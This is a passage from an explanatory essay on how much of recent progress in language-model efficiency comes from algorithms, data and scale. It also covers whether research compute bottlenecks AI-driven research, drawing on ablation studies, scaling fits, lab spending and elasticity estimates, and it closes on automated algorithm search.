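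Outside estimates are mostly lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a guess of about 4× a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. It also cites a figure of about 3× a year, based on the falling price of using open models and adjusted for cheaper hardware. That figure reflects the cost of running models, so it is only a rough check on the cost of training them.

Ho found a rate of 10 times a year hard to reconcile with what has changed inside the models. At that rate, the methods behind DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient than those behind GPT-2, which appeared almost six years earlier, yet the two designs are not very different. The nanochat comparison found a factor of about 27 over seven years, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. Over the same period, a rate of 3 times a year would give a factor of about 2,200, and 10 times a year would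 give ten million. Nanochat leaves out much of what large companies know, but that can hardly explain the whole gap.

Ho attributed much of the measured progress to better data and a few scale-dependent innovations. Researchers cannot test this with statistics on released models, because developers adopted new designs, better data and larger training runs together. A new idea that saves compute at every size and an old idea that helps only in large runs can produce the same downward trend in required compute. To tell them apart, researchers would need to know, for example, how GPT-4's original recipe would have performed with ten times the compute, and no company has released such a model.

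## Training experiments that separate algorithms, data and scale

Researchers who train their own models can change one factor and keep the rest fixed. They can't afford to do this at the scale of GPT-4, so they train small models and extrapolate. Hans Gundlach of MIT and colleagues did this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* to find out which innovations accounted for the estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023.

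### Reverting one improvement at a time

In an ablation experiment, a researcher removes or reverts one component of a model and measures how much worse the model performs. Gundlach and colleagues took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced its components with older versions, one at a time. They measured how much more compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that every version could reach. That loss is equivalent to choosing the next token from 200 equally likely options, compared with eight for the 10-billion-parameter model in the earlier example.

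| Newer component | What it does | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation before each layer instead of after | Keeps signals in a stable range | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Sets the size of each adjustment in training | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding | Tells the model where each token stands | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms signals inside a layer | 1.17 |
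| RMSNorm instead of LayerNorm | Simplifies the normalisation | 1.09 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Shrink the adjustments as training proceeds | Under 1.05 |

These gains do not multiply. Gundlach and colleagues built a "Retro" transformer that combined the old activation function, normalisation, position encoding and schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern transformer would be 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

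Their explanation is that components of the same age work better together. A Model T engine would run worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, so anyone who compared the two engines in a modern car would overrate the newer one. The exact shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves raises the figure from 1.33 to 2.7. A sum of announced improvements is also suspect because Gundlach and colleagues found that papers introducing an innovation usually report larger gains than later comparisons by other people.

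Three more factors come from the literature: 2 for mixture-of-experts models, which divide a network into many parts and use only a few of them for each token, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of cutting text into tokens. Multiplied by the measured 7.9, these give about 76. The 22,000 estimated from released models is about 290 times what the experiments can account for at this scale.

### An advantage that grows with compute

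Most of the missing factor could come from innovations that help more in larger runs. The main candidate is the switch from LSTMs to transformers. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary of what it has read, while a transformer can refer directly to every earlier token in the passage. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters to about 20 million for LSTMs and 29 million for transformers. They then fitted a curve to the best loss at each level of compute, C:

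loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The floor of 1.9 is the same for every design, and a larger α means the rest of the loss falls faster as compute grows. Gundlach and colleagues found α = 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. The two transformers have nearly the same exponent, so they treat the four components that differ between them as scale-invariant. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so its disadvantage grows with compute.

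Setting the LSTM's curve equal to the Retro transformer's shows that the LSTM's compute has to rise as the transformer's compute to the power 0.089/0.067, or about 1.33. Ten times the compute for the transformer therefore requires 21 times the compute for a matching LSTM, so the transformer's advantage roughly doubles with every factor of ten. The advantage is a factor of about 6 at 10^15 FLOP and about 1,300 at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the compute budget of 2023. Ho and colleagues had used data on released models to estimate the gain from transformers at a factor of about 7, but their formula made it nearly the same at every scale.

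The second scale-dependent change is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and data. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised spending most of any extra compute on larger models. Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that model size and data should grow at roughly equal rates, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate it. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from Hoffmann's scaling law instead of running an experiment. With 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the two recommendations come to this:

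| | Kaplan | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50 billion | 5.8 billion |
| Training tokens | 43 billion | 373 billion |
| Error from limited model size | 0.09 | 0.19 |
| Error from limited data | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Total loss | 2.22 | 2.12 |

The Kaplan model is too large for the amount of text it is trained on. A Chinchilla-style model could reach the same loss of 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute. The same formula gives a saving of only about 1.2 times at 10^20 FLOP, and about 7 times at 10^23 FLOP. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the mistake lasted two years because it made little difference until training runs became very large, and because finding it required many expensive runs.

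Gundlach and colleagues split the total gain up to 2023 as follows. The shares are shares of the logarithm, because the gains multiply.

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer with Kaplan's balance | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's balance to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All scale-invariant innovations | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | 3,360 | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total gain. The total gain is equivalent to 2.1 times a year, compared with 2.83 in the study of released models, based on a halving time that Gundlach and colleagues round to 8 months. They suggest that better data, better tokenisers, many small innovations or an error in the exponents could explain the remaining gap, which is a factor of 6.5.

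On this account, most of the progress came from one new architecture, which supports the view that AI advances through occasional fundamental ideas. The same curves can be used to estimate how much compute would have made up for not having that architecture. An LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP to match a well-balanced transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-4's training run is estimated to have used slightly more than the LSTM would need, so that much compute was available by 2023. To match a transformer trained with as much compute as GPT-4, an LSTM would need about 3 × 10^29 FLOP, or 600 times as much as the largest training runs of 2025.

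### The same models improving by 63% a year, or not at all

When an innovation's benefit changes with scale, the measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on which older method is used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains a mixture-of-experts transformer every year, using the same recipe but exponentially more compute. They assume that mixture-of-experts designs are twice as efficient as "dense" transformers at every size. The gain over dense transformers therefore stays at twofold, and algorithmic progress by that measure is 0% a year. The gain over LSTMs, however, grows by about 63% a year as compute increases.

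Nobody in this example invented anything after the first year. The 63% comes from training compute, which would have to grow about 4.4-fold a year to produce it. This is hard to see when progress is measured in effective compute. When a developer trains the same transformer recipe with ten times the compute, its effective compute relative to LSTMs rises 21-fold. Analysts usually attribute a factor of 10 to compute and 2.1 to algorithms, although the algorithm is the same. A forecaster who extends the 2.1 as a separate trend would be wrong to expect it to continue if compute stopped growing.

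Byrnes describes another way the two get mixed up. Suppose a company runs its chips at 60% of their maximum speed, buys many more, and finds that communication between them cuts the figure to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. They might report a 1.5-fold improvement in algorithms, but an outsider would see only more chips running as well as before. Byrnes suspects that such cases inflate Dario Amodei's guess that algorithms improve about 4-fold a year. Over seven years that would be a factor of 16,000, which Byrnes finds implausible.

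Scale-dependence doesn't necessarily explain away the estimates from released models. A reader of Byrnes's essay pointed out that the data include many transformers of different sizes from different years. If later models were no better than earlier ones trained with the same compute, the statistics should in principle show no progress after 2018. This is a good objection, but compute and date rise together so closely in the data that the fit may not separate their effects well.

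*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) weakens the assumption that mixture-of-experts designs always double compute efficiency. The researchers trained over 300 models of up to 28 billion parameters at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. The advantage over dense models grew with compute and with the share of the network that stays idle for each token. The researchers predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP for a design that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained such a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for any token. On the same trillion tokens, it slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters that took over seven times the computation.

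If the gain grows, the imaginary developer's models would show progress even against dense transformers, but again only because the runs get larger. Replacing the 2 in the 2023 total with a 7 would raise the total to about 12,000, and scale-dependent changes would account for 97% of it. Those figures are too high for 2023, because the most efficient designs came later. Tian's work is still important support for Gundlach's main claim, because the test run used roughly 5 × 10^21 FLOP, about 50,000 times as much as the largest LSTM run.

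### Extrapolating from very small models

The LSTM runs stopped at around 10^17 FLOP, so the headline figure depends on extending a curve by five orders of magnitude. The experiments were meant to explain an estimate of 22,000 by Anson Ho. In his Epoch AI essay, Ho called this extension of the curve "heroically extrapolating" and added that the degree of scale-dependence might change with scale.

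Gundlach and colleagues tested how much their estimate of the total gain depends on the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's. When they held the loss measured at 10^16 FLOP fixed and made the gap a quarter smaller or larger, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding any measured loss fixed, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. An earlier version of the paper put the total at 6,930. The agreement with the 22,000 estimate to within a factor of 6.5 is therefore weak evidence that either figure is right. Two changes account for most of the gain in all these variants.

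Differences in tuning could also explain part of the gap. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but very little time on large LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each type of network, and found that adding a second layer or dropout, a standard technique against over-fitting, made the LSTM worse. But they acknowledge that better settings could still narrow the gap. Plain gradient descent, for instance, looked hopeless for transformers until other researchers found that it works reasonably well with small batches of data.

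Some of their settings may also have favoured one architecture over the other. The LSTM's training signal reached back only 32 tokens, which could have hurt its performance, but both networks read passages of only 128 tokens, which gives a transformer little chance to use its direct access to distant text. Earlier evidence is mixed. According to Gundlach and colleagues, Droppo and Elibol (2021) found that transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, whereas Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference between architectures in how much translation models gain from extra data.

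The experiments also leave out post-training. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in its August 2026 *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is probably scale-dependent too. A model has to solve some problems before training can reward its successes, and small models seem to stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has measured how the gain varies with compute. Ho gave a reason to think scale-dependence can't be the whole explanation. Models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which he thought better data explained more easily.

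### Whether most of the progress is in the data

Beren Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, argued that forecasters put everything except compute under "algorithms" and so overlook data, which he considered the most important part. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba whose architecture and training set-up he considered practically identical to those of Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 performs far better, and he attributed almost all of the difference to its training data. Its data set is larger and much closer to the tasks people test, with a lot of artificially generated mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on random web pages, and it is probably better than Qwen3 on text such as old, obscure forum posts.

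He also pointed out that two companies that supply training data, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Most of it apparently came from large AI developers, who pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers. Beren Millidge compared this to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote down specialists' knowledge as rules. It made him expect advanced AI somewhat later, because a system that needs so much hand-prepared material seems to lack the ability to learn that such an AI would have.

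Brooks had made much the same observation about image recognition. Beren Millidge admitted that he had no detailed evidence, and the comparison of Qwen3 with Llama 2 does not separate the quality of data from its quantity. He proposed training models with an old and a new recipe, each on old and new data and with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

In September 2026 two researchers published a larger version of that test. They took seven public model recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, and seven public data sets from the same years. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, an openly documented language model. The data sets ran from OpenWebText, a small imitation of the Reddit-linked pages used to train GPT-2, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection of web pages selected by a trained filter. They trained models on combinations of recipe and data set, using 10^17 to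 10^19 FLOP. Loss on a fixed text would have favoured whichever data set most resembled that text, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions.

At 10^19 FLOP, switching from the 2019 data set to the 2025 one had the same effect as multiplying compute by 12.0, and switching from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 one had the same effect as multiplying it by 3.7. The yearly gains were 1.51 times for data and 1.24 times for recipes. Changing both together gave a gain of 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years (1.57^6), compared with about 44 times if the two separate gains are multiplied (12.0 × 3.7).

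Switching to the new data reduces the compute needed by more than switching to the new recipe, but the size of the difference depends on which change comes first. The 2019 recipe and data needed 10^19 FLOP to reach their score. With the 2025 data, the old recipe needs about 8.3 × 10^17 FLOP to reach it, and the new recipe then lowers this to about 6.7 × 10^17, a further reduction by a factor of 1.25. If the recipe changes first, it reduces compute by a factor of 3.7, and the new data then reduce it by a factor of about 4.

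The two researchers described the gains as mostly independent, because adding a data effect to a recipe effect explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at 3.16 × 10^18 FLOP. This does not carry over to compute savings, where the factor is about two-thirds smaller than expected.

They also warned against concluding that work on recipes hardly mattered, because they thought its main contribution was to make large training runs workable. As models, passages and clusters of chips grow, the adjustments made during training can become far too large or shrink to almost nothing, memory can run out, and communication can become too slow. Many innovations remove one of these obstacles, so they save little or no computing power in small runs where the obstacles don't arise. There was a hint of the problem even at the experiment's own scale, where the recipe based on GPT-3 became unstable on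 one of the data sets.

### Why the value of data may change with scale

Filtering helps small models because they have little capacity to waste on bad text. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, tested whether it still helps with more compute. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and made five filtered versions of it. The strictest kept 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version, repeating the text as often as was useful.

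With 15 million parameters, the model trained on the unfiltered sample stayed behind most of the five models trained on filtered data, however long it trained. With 330 million or more, it eventually beat all five. Large models even benefited from extra documents whose words were in random order, presumably because a document that mentions both "France" and "Paris" is informative in any order. The advantage of filtering therefore shrinks as models get larger, whereas the advantage of transformers grows.

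Mohri and colleagues estimated that a collection of 240 trillion tokens would become more useful without a common filter at about 10^30 FLOP. This is 2,000 times the largest training runs of 2025, so the result isn't a reason to stop filtering now, but it suggests that the factor of 12 measured at 10^19 FLOP would be smaller in a frontier run. However, the grid of recipes and data sets covered only public collections, mostly different selections from the same web pages. It did not include the expert-written and artificial data on which companies spend the most, which could be worth more at large scale.

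Data and scale-dependence also explain different measurements. The 22,000 estimate and Gundlach's experiments both use loss on ordinary text, and Byrnes notes that better training data improve this loss only slightly. Benchmark scores rise more when the training data resemble the questions. Better data can therefore help explain why rates measured on benchmarks are often higher, but they can explain little of the progress in text prediction that remains unaccounted for.

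### What remains for the core learning algorithm

Byrnes counts the transformer as one important idea, and the correction of Kaplan's balance as the repair of a mistake. His estimate of less than a factor of 10 for everything else since 2018, which is about 30% a year, has three parts:

- about 3 for mixture-of-experts designs
- at most 1.5 for the small components that Gundlach and colleagues tested, together with better tokenisers
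- perhaps 2 for newer techniques that they did not test

He puts other kinds of progress in separate categories. Some innovations let models handle much longer passages, which he considers very important but could not quantify. Optimising for particular chips can save a lot, but the gains are limited because no chip can exceed its maximum speed. Better data and distillation raise benchmark performance. Reinforcement learning, tool use and image handling let models do new things, and he doesn't think a saving in compute describes them well.

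One reader objected that Gundlach and colleagues had tested six innovations while the field had produced more than forty, and listed over a dozen from the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2. The reader estimated that one of them, a training method called Muon, was worth a factor of 2, which would account for everything Byrnes allowed for untested techniques. A co-author of the MIT paper replied that it covers only innovations up to 2023. The ablations suggest that many techniques used together give a much smaller gain than their individual gains multiplied, so the objection doesn't show that the total is far above 10. Still, Byrnes's figure is closer to an informed guess than a measurement.

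The same reader observed that Gopher, a 2021 model from DeepMind, reached a given score on a test of common sense with about a tenth of the compute that two public models from 2023 needed. Nothing in DeepMind's published method obviously accounts for this. Byrnes replied that Gopher had trained on about 20 times as much text from books, but unpublished techniques would explain the difference equally well, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

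Byrnes thinks a tenfold gain in eight years suggests that, once researchers had the transformer, they quickly approached the best efficiency their data and hardware allowed. He sees this history as support for one side of an older argument, in which the other side holds that getting there takes thousands of person-years. He makes an exception for shifts to a different kind of method, which he expects advanced AI to require. This evidence neither confirms nor refutes that expectation, because small gains within one design can't show whether a better design exists.

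### Developers with little compute

If the largest gains appear only in large runs, developers with small budgets have benefited much less from published ideas. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved by a factor of perhaps 20 over the decade for someone training with 10^16 FLOP, which is less than the factor of 32 that Moore's law would give, while the gain at the frontier was in the thousands. Small developers can also mistake a valuable idea for a useless one, because a method that reduces compute by 10% at 10^17 FLOP might reduce it by a factor of ten at 10^25, and another might look worse than the existing method until the runs are large enough.

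Forethought used figures from the first version of the MIT paper to compare a developer who follows the frontier with one whose compute never grows. From 2017 to 2025, the first gained a factor of 21,400, or a doubling about every 7 months. The second, fixed at 10^18 FLOP, gained a factor of 155, or a doubling about every 13 months. Nearly all of the second developer's gain came from the arrival of the transformer.

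Better data partly make up for this. Filtered public data sets are free to download and seem to help most at small scale. A small developer can also train on the outputs of larger models.

The difference matters for proposals to limit the size of training runs. A draft international agreement discussed by Forethought would set the limit at 10^24 FLOP, and also restrict research, on the grounds that the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year. If much of that fall depends on ever-larger runs, a limit would stay effective for longer than the trend implies, and restrictions on research would be less necessary. But a limit would not prevent someone from finding a new architecture that performs well with less compute than the limit allows. On Gundlach's curves, switching from LSTMs to transformers would make training about 5,000 times more compute-efficient at 10^24 FLOP, so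 another discovery of that size could undo the effect of the limit.

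## Whether finding better algorithms itself takes computing power

Someone with limited compute would first have to find the new architecture, and that search might also take a lot of compute. If Moravec was right that faster machines lead to new insight, a shortage of compute slows the discovery of new ideas as well as training runs.

This question matters most if AI systems take over the research. A company could then have the equivalent of a million extra researchers and no more chips than before. Progress could speed up enormously or hardly at all, depending on how well thinking can replace experiments.

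### Ideas that work only at some sizes

Researchers usually can't tell by reasoning alone whether a change to a network will help, so they train models with and without it. Small runs use little computing power, but their results can fail to hold at larger scale. Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, said that many changes "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted in Epoch AI's essay on software progress).

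The essay also gives two examples of the opposite case, where someone could have had the idea early but only larger runs could show that it worked. These are training on people's ratings of a model's answers and training a model to reason before it answers. Both would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, though they matter a great deal for models the size of GPT-4.

Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago's XLab, reports that his team found that the improvements that add most to capabilities at scale generally take the most compute to find and confirm.

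### What laboratories spend on experiments

AI companies pay for a lot of experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. Press reports on documents for investors gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but the $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which put the full research cost at $2 billion. It also estimated that the final training runs of OpenAI's released models cost roughly $500 million.

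In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) made the same comparison for two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | Period of spending | Research and development compute | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
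| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The remaining 77% to 90% is an upper limit on the share for experiments, because it also covers generating artificial training data and training models that the companies never released. These percentages are also shares of spending. Experiments probably make up a smaller share of the actual computation, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, while researchers fix faults or wait between runs.

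Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments, since they can copy what already works. Z.ai doesn't fit this expectation. MiniMax does, but its figure depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million.

Two more recent sources do not separate experiments from final training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts research and training at roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute, and serving users at the other half. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

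Research compute now also has to be split between experiments and AI assistants. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months (quoted in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, 2026).

This spending shows that companies think experiments are worth the money, but not how much progress they would lose by running a tenth as many.

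### A formula for researchers and compute

Economists describe how two inputs combine with a production function. The usual choice here is the one with a constant elasticity of substitution:

F = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is the effective amount of research, K is experiment compute, L is researchers' effort, and γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. If they are complements, a shortage of one limits what the other can add. When σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

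Suppose researchers' effort and experiment compute have equal weights and both start at 1. Effort grows 100-fold while compute stays fixed. If σ is 2, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is 1/2, and research rises to (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 10)² = 5.5², or about 30 times its old level. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and research rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98 times its old level.

| Elasticity σ | Research with 100 times the effort | Research with unlimited effort |
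|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 times | No limit |
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.98 times | 2 times |
| Near 0 | Hardly any increase | Hardly any increase |

The row for 0.83 corresponds to a case in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, which finds that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about 30-fold. Compute would be a bottleneck in that case, but a 30-fold speed-up would still be drastic, so it matters how far below 1 the elasticity is.

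### Estimates from four laboratories

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI (2016–2024), DeepMind (2014–2024), Anthropic (2022–2024) and DeepSeek (2023–2024). They assumed that each company gets its research done as cheaply as it can. When staff become more expensive relative to compute, such a company uses more compute per person, and the change is larger if compute can easily replace people. The formula then implies:

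ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + a constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of compute. With σ = 2, a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute leads to about 2% more compute per person. Whitfill and Wu put the data together from several sources:

- They took the number of employees from the business database PitchBook, which doesn't separate researchers from other staff.
- For wages, they used the accounts of DeepMind and the early OpenAI, and filled the gaps with job advertisements and salary websites.
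- The price of compute was the rental price per FLOP of the chips that each company was probably using.
- For research compute, they took a third of Epoch AI's estimate of each company's training compute. The Information, a news site, had reported that OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year.

The baseline estimate of σ was 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

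They then allowed for the growth of frontier models. An experiment large enough to guide the design of GPT-2 may be far too small to guide that of GPT-4, so they replaced K with the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which is research compute divided by training compute. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of frontier-scale experiments grows with them.

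The two versions reach different results because the baseline uses the price of a FLOP, while the second uses the price of a frontier-sized experiment. Over the decade, compute took a growing share of spending and wages a shrinking one, while a FLOP became much cheaper relative to wages. Companies that spend a growing share of their budget on something that is getting cheaper are using it to replace other things, so in the baseline, compute and labor are substitutes. But frontier runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. For example, if the price of a FLOP halves while the frontier run becomes ten times larger, the experiment costs five times as much. Companies that spend a growing share on something that is getting more expensive apparently can't do without it, so in the second version, compute and labor are complements.

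Whitfill and Wu thought the baseline had somewhat better data. But if the baseline described research correctly, adding training compute to the regression should not have changed the estimate of σ, which instead fell from 2.58 to about zero.

That test is weaker than it looks because they set research compute to a third of training compute everywhere. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends entirely on how headcounts changed. They admitted that the estimate "could be badly wrong" for this reason. A different fixed ratio would not affect the results, since the constant in the equation absorbs it, but a ratio that changed over the decade could distort both.

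The baseline estimate isn't robust either. It fell to 1.49 when Whitfill and Wu used only the years from 2020, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. A value of 0.89 is too close to 1 to be evidence for either substitutes or complements. The second version stayed near or below zero in these checks. Given fewer than 30 data points and the fixed ratio, I would not put much weight on either estimate, and Whitfill and Wu didn't either.

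### The compute behind individual innovations

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had used in the first stage of training. For each, he added up the FLOP used by all the experiments in the paper that introduced it and noted how powerful the hardware was.

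Discovering the transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. That is less than a ten-millionth of the computing power used in the largest training runs of 2025. The transformer fits Josephson's pattern poorly, because its advantage seems to grow more with scale than that of any other innovation, yet it took relatively little computing power to discover. RMSNorm, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be worth a factor of only 1.09, took three times as much.

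Nine of the 36 innovations used a negligible amount of calculation. Most innovations of this kind do the same mathematics more efficiently, so researchers don't need a full training run to check that the model comes out the same. They may still need many chips for a short time. The ZeRO paper, which introduced a method for training across many chips, used hardware equal to about 50 H100s.

Among the other innovations, the compute used grew 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). Computing power per dollar improved only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips can't explain the growth.

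Barnett also found that about half of the innovations would have stayed within a legal cap equal to GPT-2's training compute, and about half within a limit of eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls on chips are unlikely to do so in rival countries. If the trend continues, however, the median innovation that needs training runs will use about 10^24 FLOP by 2028. The limit in the draft agreement that Forethought discussed could then start to restrict research as well as large models.

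Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, earlier work that an innovation built on, and most later tests at larger scale. Much of what companies spend on experiments probably falls into these categories. But the researchers had little reason to economise and might have managed with less computing power. Barnett also counted every innovation equally, so the half that fits under a cap could account for far more or far less than half of the progress.

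### Getting by with fewer large runs

Those who doubt that compute is a bottleneck argue that good researchers waste fewer experiments because they can choose more promising ideas, design more informative tests and stop bad runs early. Barnett expects researchers to do more of this if compute becomes scarce, and to shift to innovations that need less compute.

Researchers can also extrapolate from small runs. Whitfill and Wu include this in their second version as a multiplier, x. If runs a thousandth of the frontier size reliably predict results at the frontier, x is 1,000 and the same compute allows a thousand times as many useful experiments. A constant x does not affect σ, but AI systems that extrapolated better than people would raise x and ease the bottleneck.

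Such extrapolation worked for Tian and colleagues' mixture-of-experts model but not for Kaplan and colleagues' advice on model size.

Some research needs few training runs, as Barnett's nine cases show. But much of this research finds ways to make better use of existing chips, so the chips' maximum speed limits the gains. Better training data may allow larger gains. Epoch AI's essay suggests that better practice tasks for reinforcement learning might lead to rapid progress without larger runs, though it leaves open whether the value of these tasks also depends on scale.

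Past progress is also evidence against a very low elasticity. The ratio of compute to researchers has changed by orders of magnitude. If σ for raw compute were 0.5, one of the two should by now be so scarce that adding more of the other would achieve almost nothing, yet progress has continued. This is a good argument against strong complementarity between researchers and raw compute, but it is weaker if the scarce input is frontier-sized experiments, because the size of those experiments grew along with the supply of compute.

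### Trials that vary researchers' compute

Whitfill and Wu plan to run randomised trials to measure σ directly. Ho and Whitfill also argue that the debate rests on weak data and that experiments are the best way to get better data. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the 2025 estimates inconclusive and described a possible trial. A company would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experiment compute, then compare their progress. Because the amounts would be random, the result wouldn't depend on companies' reasons for buying labour and compute.

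Such a trial would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Doubling the number of researchers may be too small a change to show how large σ is. With equal weights in the formula, twice the researchers and the same compute raise research by 46% if σ is 2 and by 33% if σ is 0.5, and a manager could hardly tell these apart. Ten times the researchers would raise it 4.3-fold or 1.8-fold, a much clearer difference. But managers at the leading companies have had little chance to see what happens when staff grow and compute doesn't. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff numbers have grown two- to threefold a year and the supply of chips about 3.3-fold.

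## Experiments in which computers search for the algorithms

Some researchers have used computers to search for better algorithms. A program proposes candidate methods, tests them and keeps the ones that score well, so a laboratory with enough chips could in principle use them to produce new ideas. How strongly an experiment supports this possibility depends on which candidates the program could reach, how little computation it needed to score them, how much human knowledge its designers built in, and what it found for the total computation it used.

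### Evolving a learning algorithm from school mathematics

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) built as little knowledge as they could into the search. The candidate algorithms were short programs made from 65 operations that people typically learn by the end of high school, such as adding two numbers or multiplying a matrix by a vector. The researchers left out calculus and every concept from machine learning. Each program had one part to set up its memory, one to make predictions and one to learn from the correct answers. In the main experiments, all three parts started empty.

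The search worked by evolution. At each step, it took ten programs at random from a population of 100, copied the best one, usually made a random change to the copy, and discarded the oldest program in the population. A change could add or remove an instruction, replace one of an instruction's inputs, or rewrite a whole part of the program.

Scoring each program took very little computation because the tasks were tiny. Most programs had to tell two kinds of object apart in small pictures reduced to between 8 and 256 numbers. One processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 programs a second. An experiment ran on 10,000 cores for five days, which at those rates would be enough to test 9 to 43 trillion programs.

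In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a simple two-layer neural network on pairs of objects that the search had not used. The best program classified 84.1% of full-size pictures correctly, compared with 82.2% for the network. It used several techniques researchers already knew, such as combining the weights from different stages of training.

Evolution also rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to calculate how each weight in a network should change. But for that experiment, Real and colleagues allowed only the operations that a two-layer network needs and fixed the number of instructions in each part. Good programs are rare even with such restrictions. On one very easy task, fitting a linear formula to data, about one random program in ten million did as well as the standard method. Evolution found such programs five times as often, and its advantage grew on harder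 tasks because it could build on partial successes.

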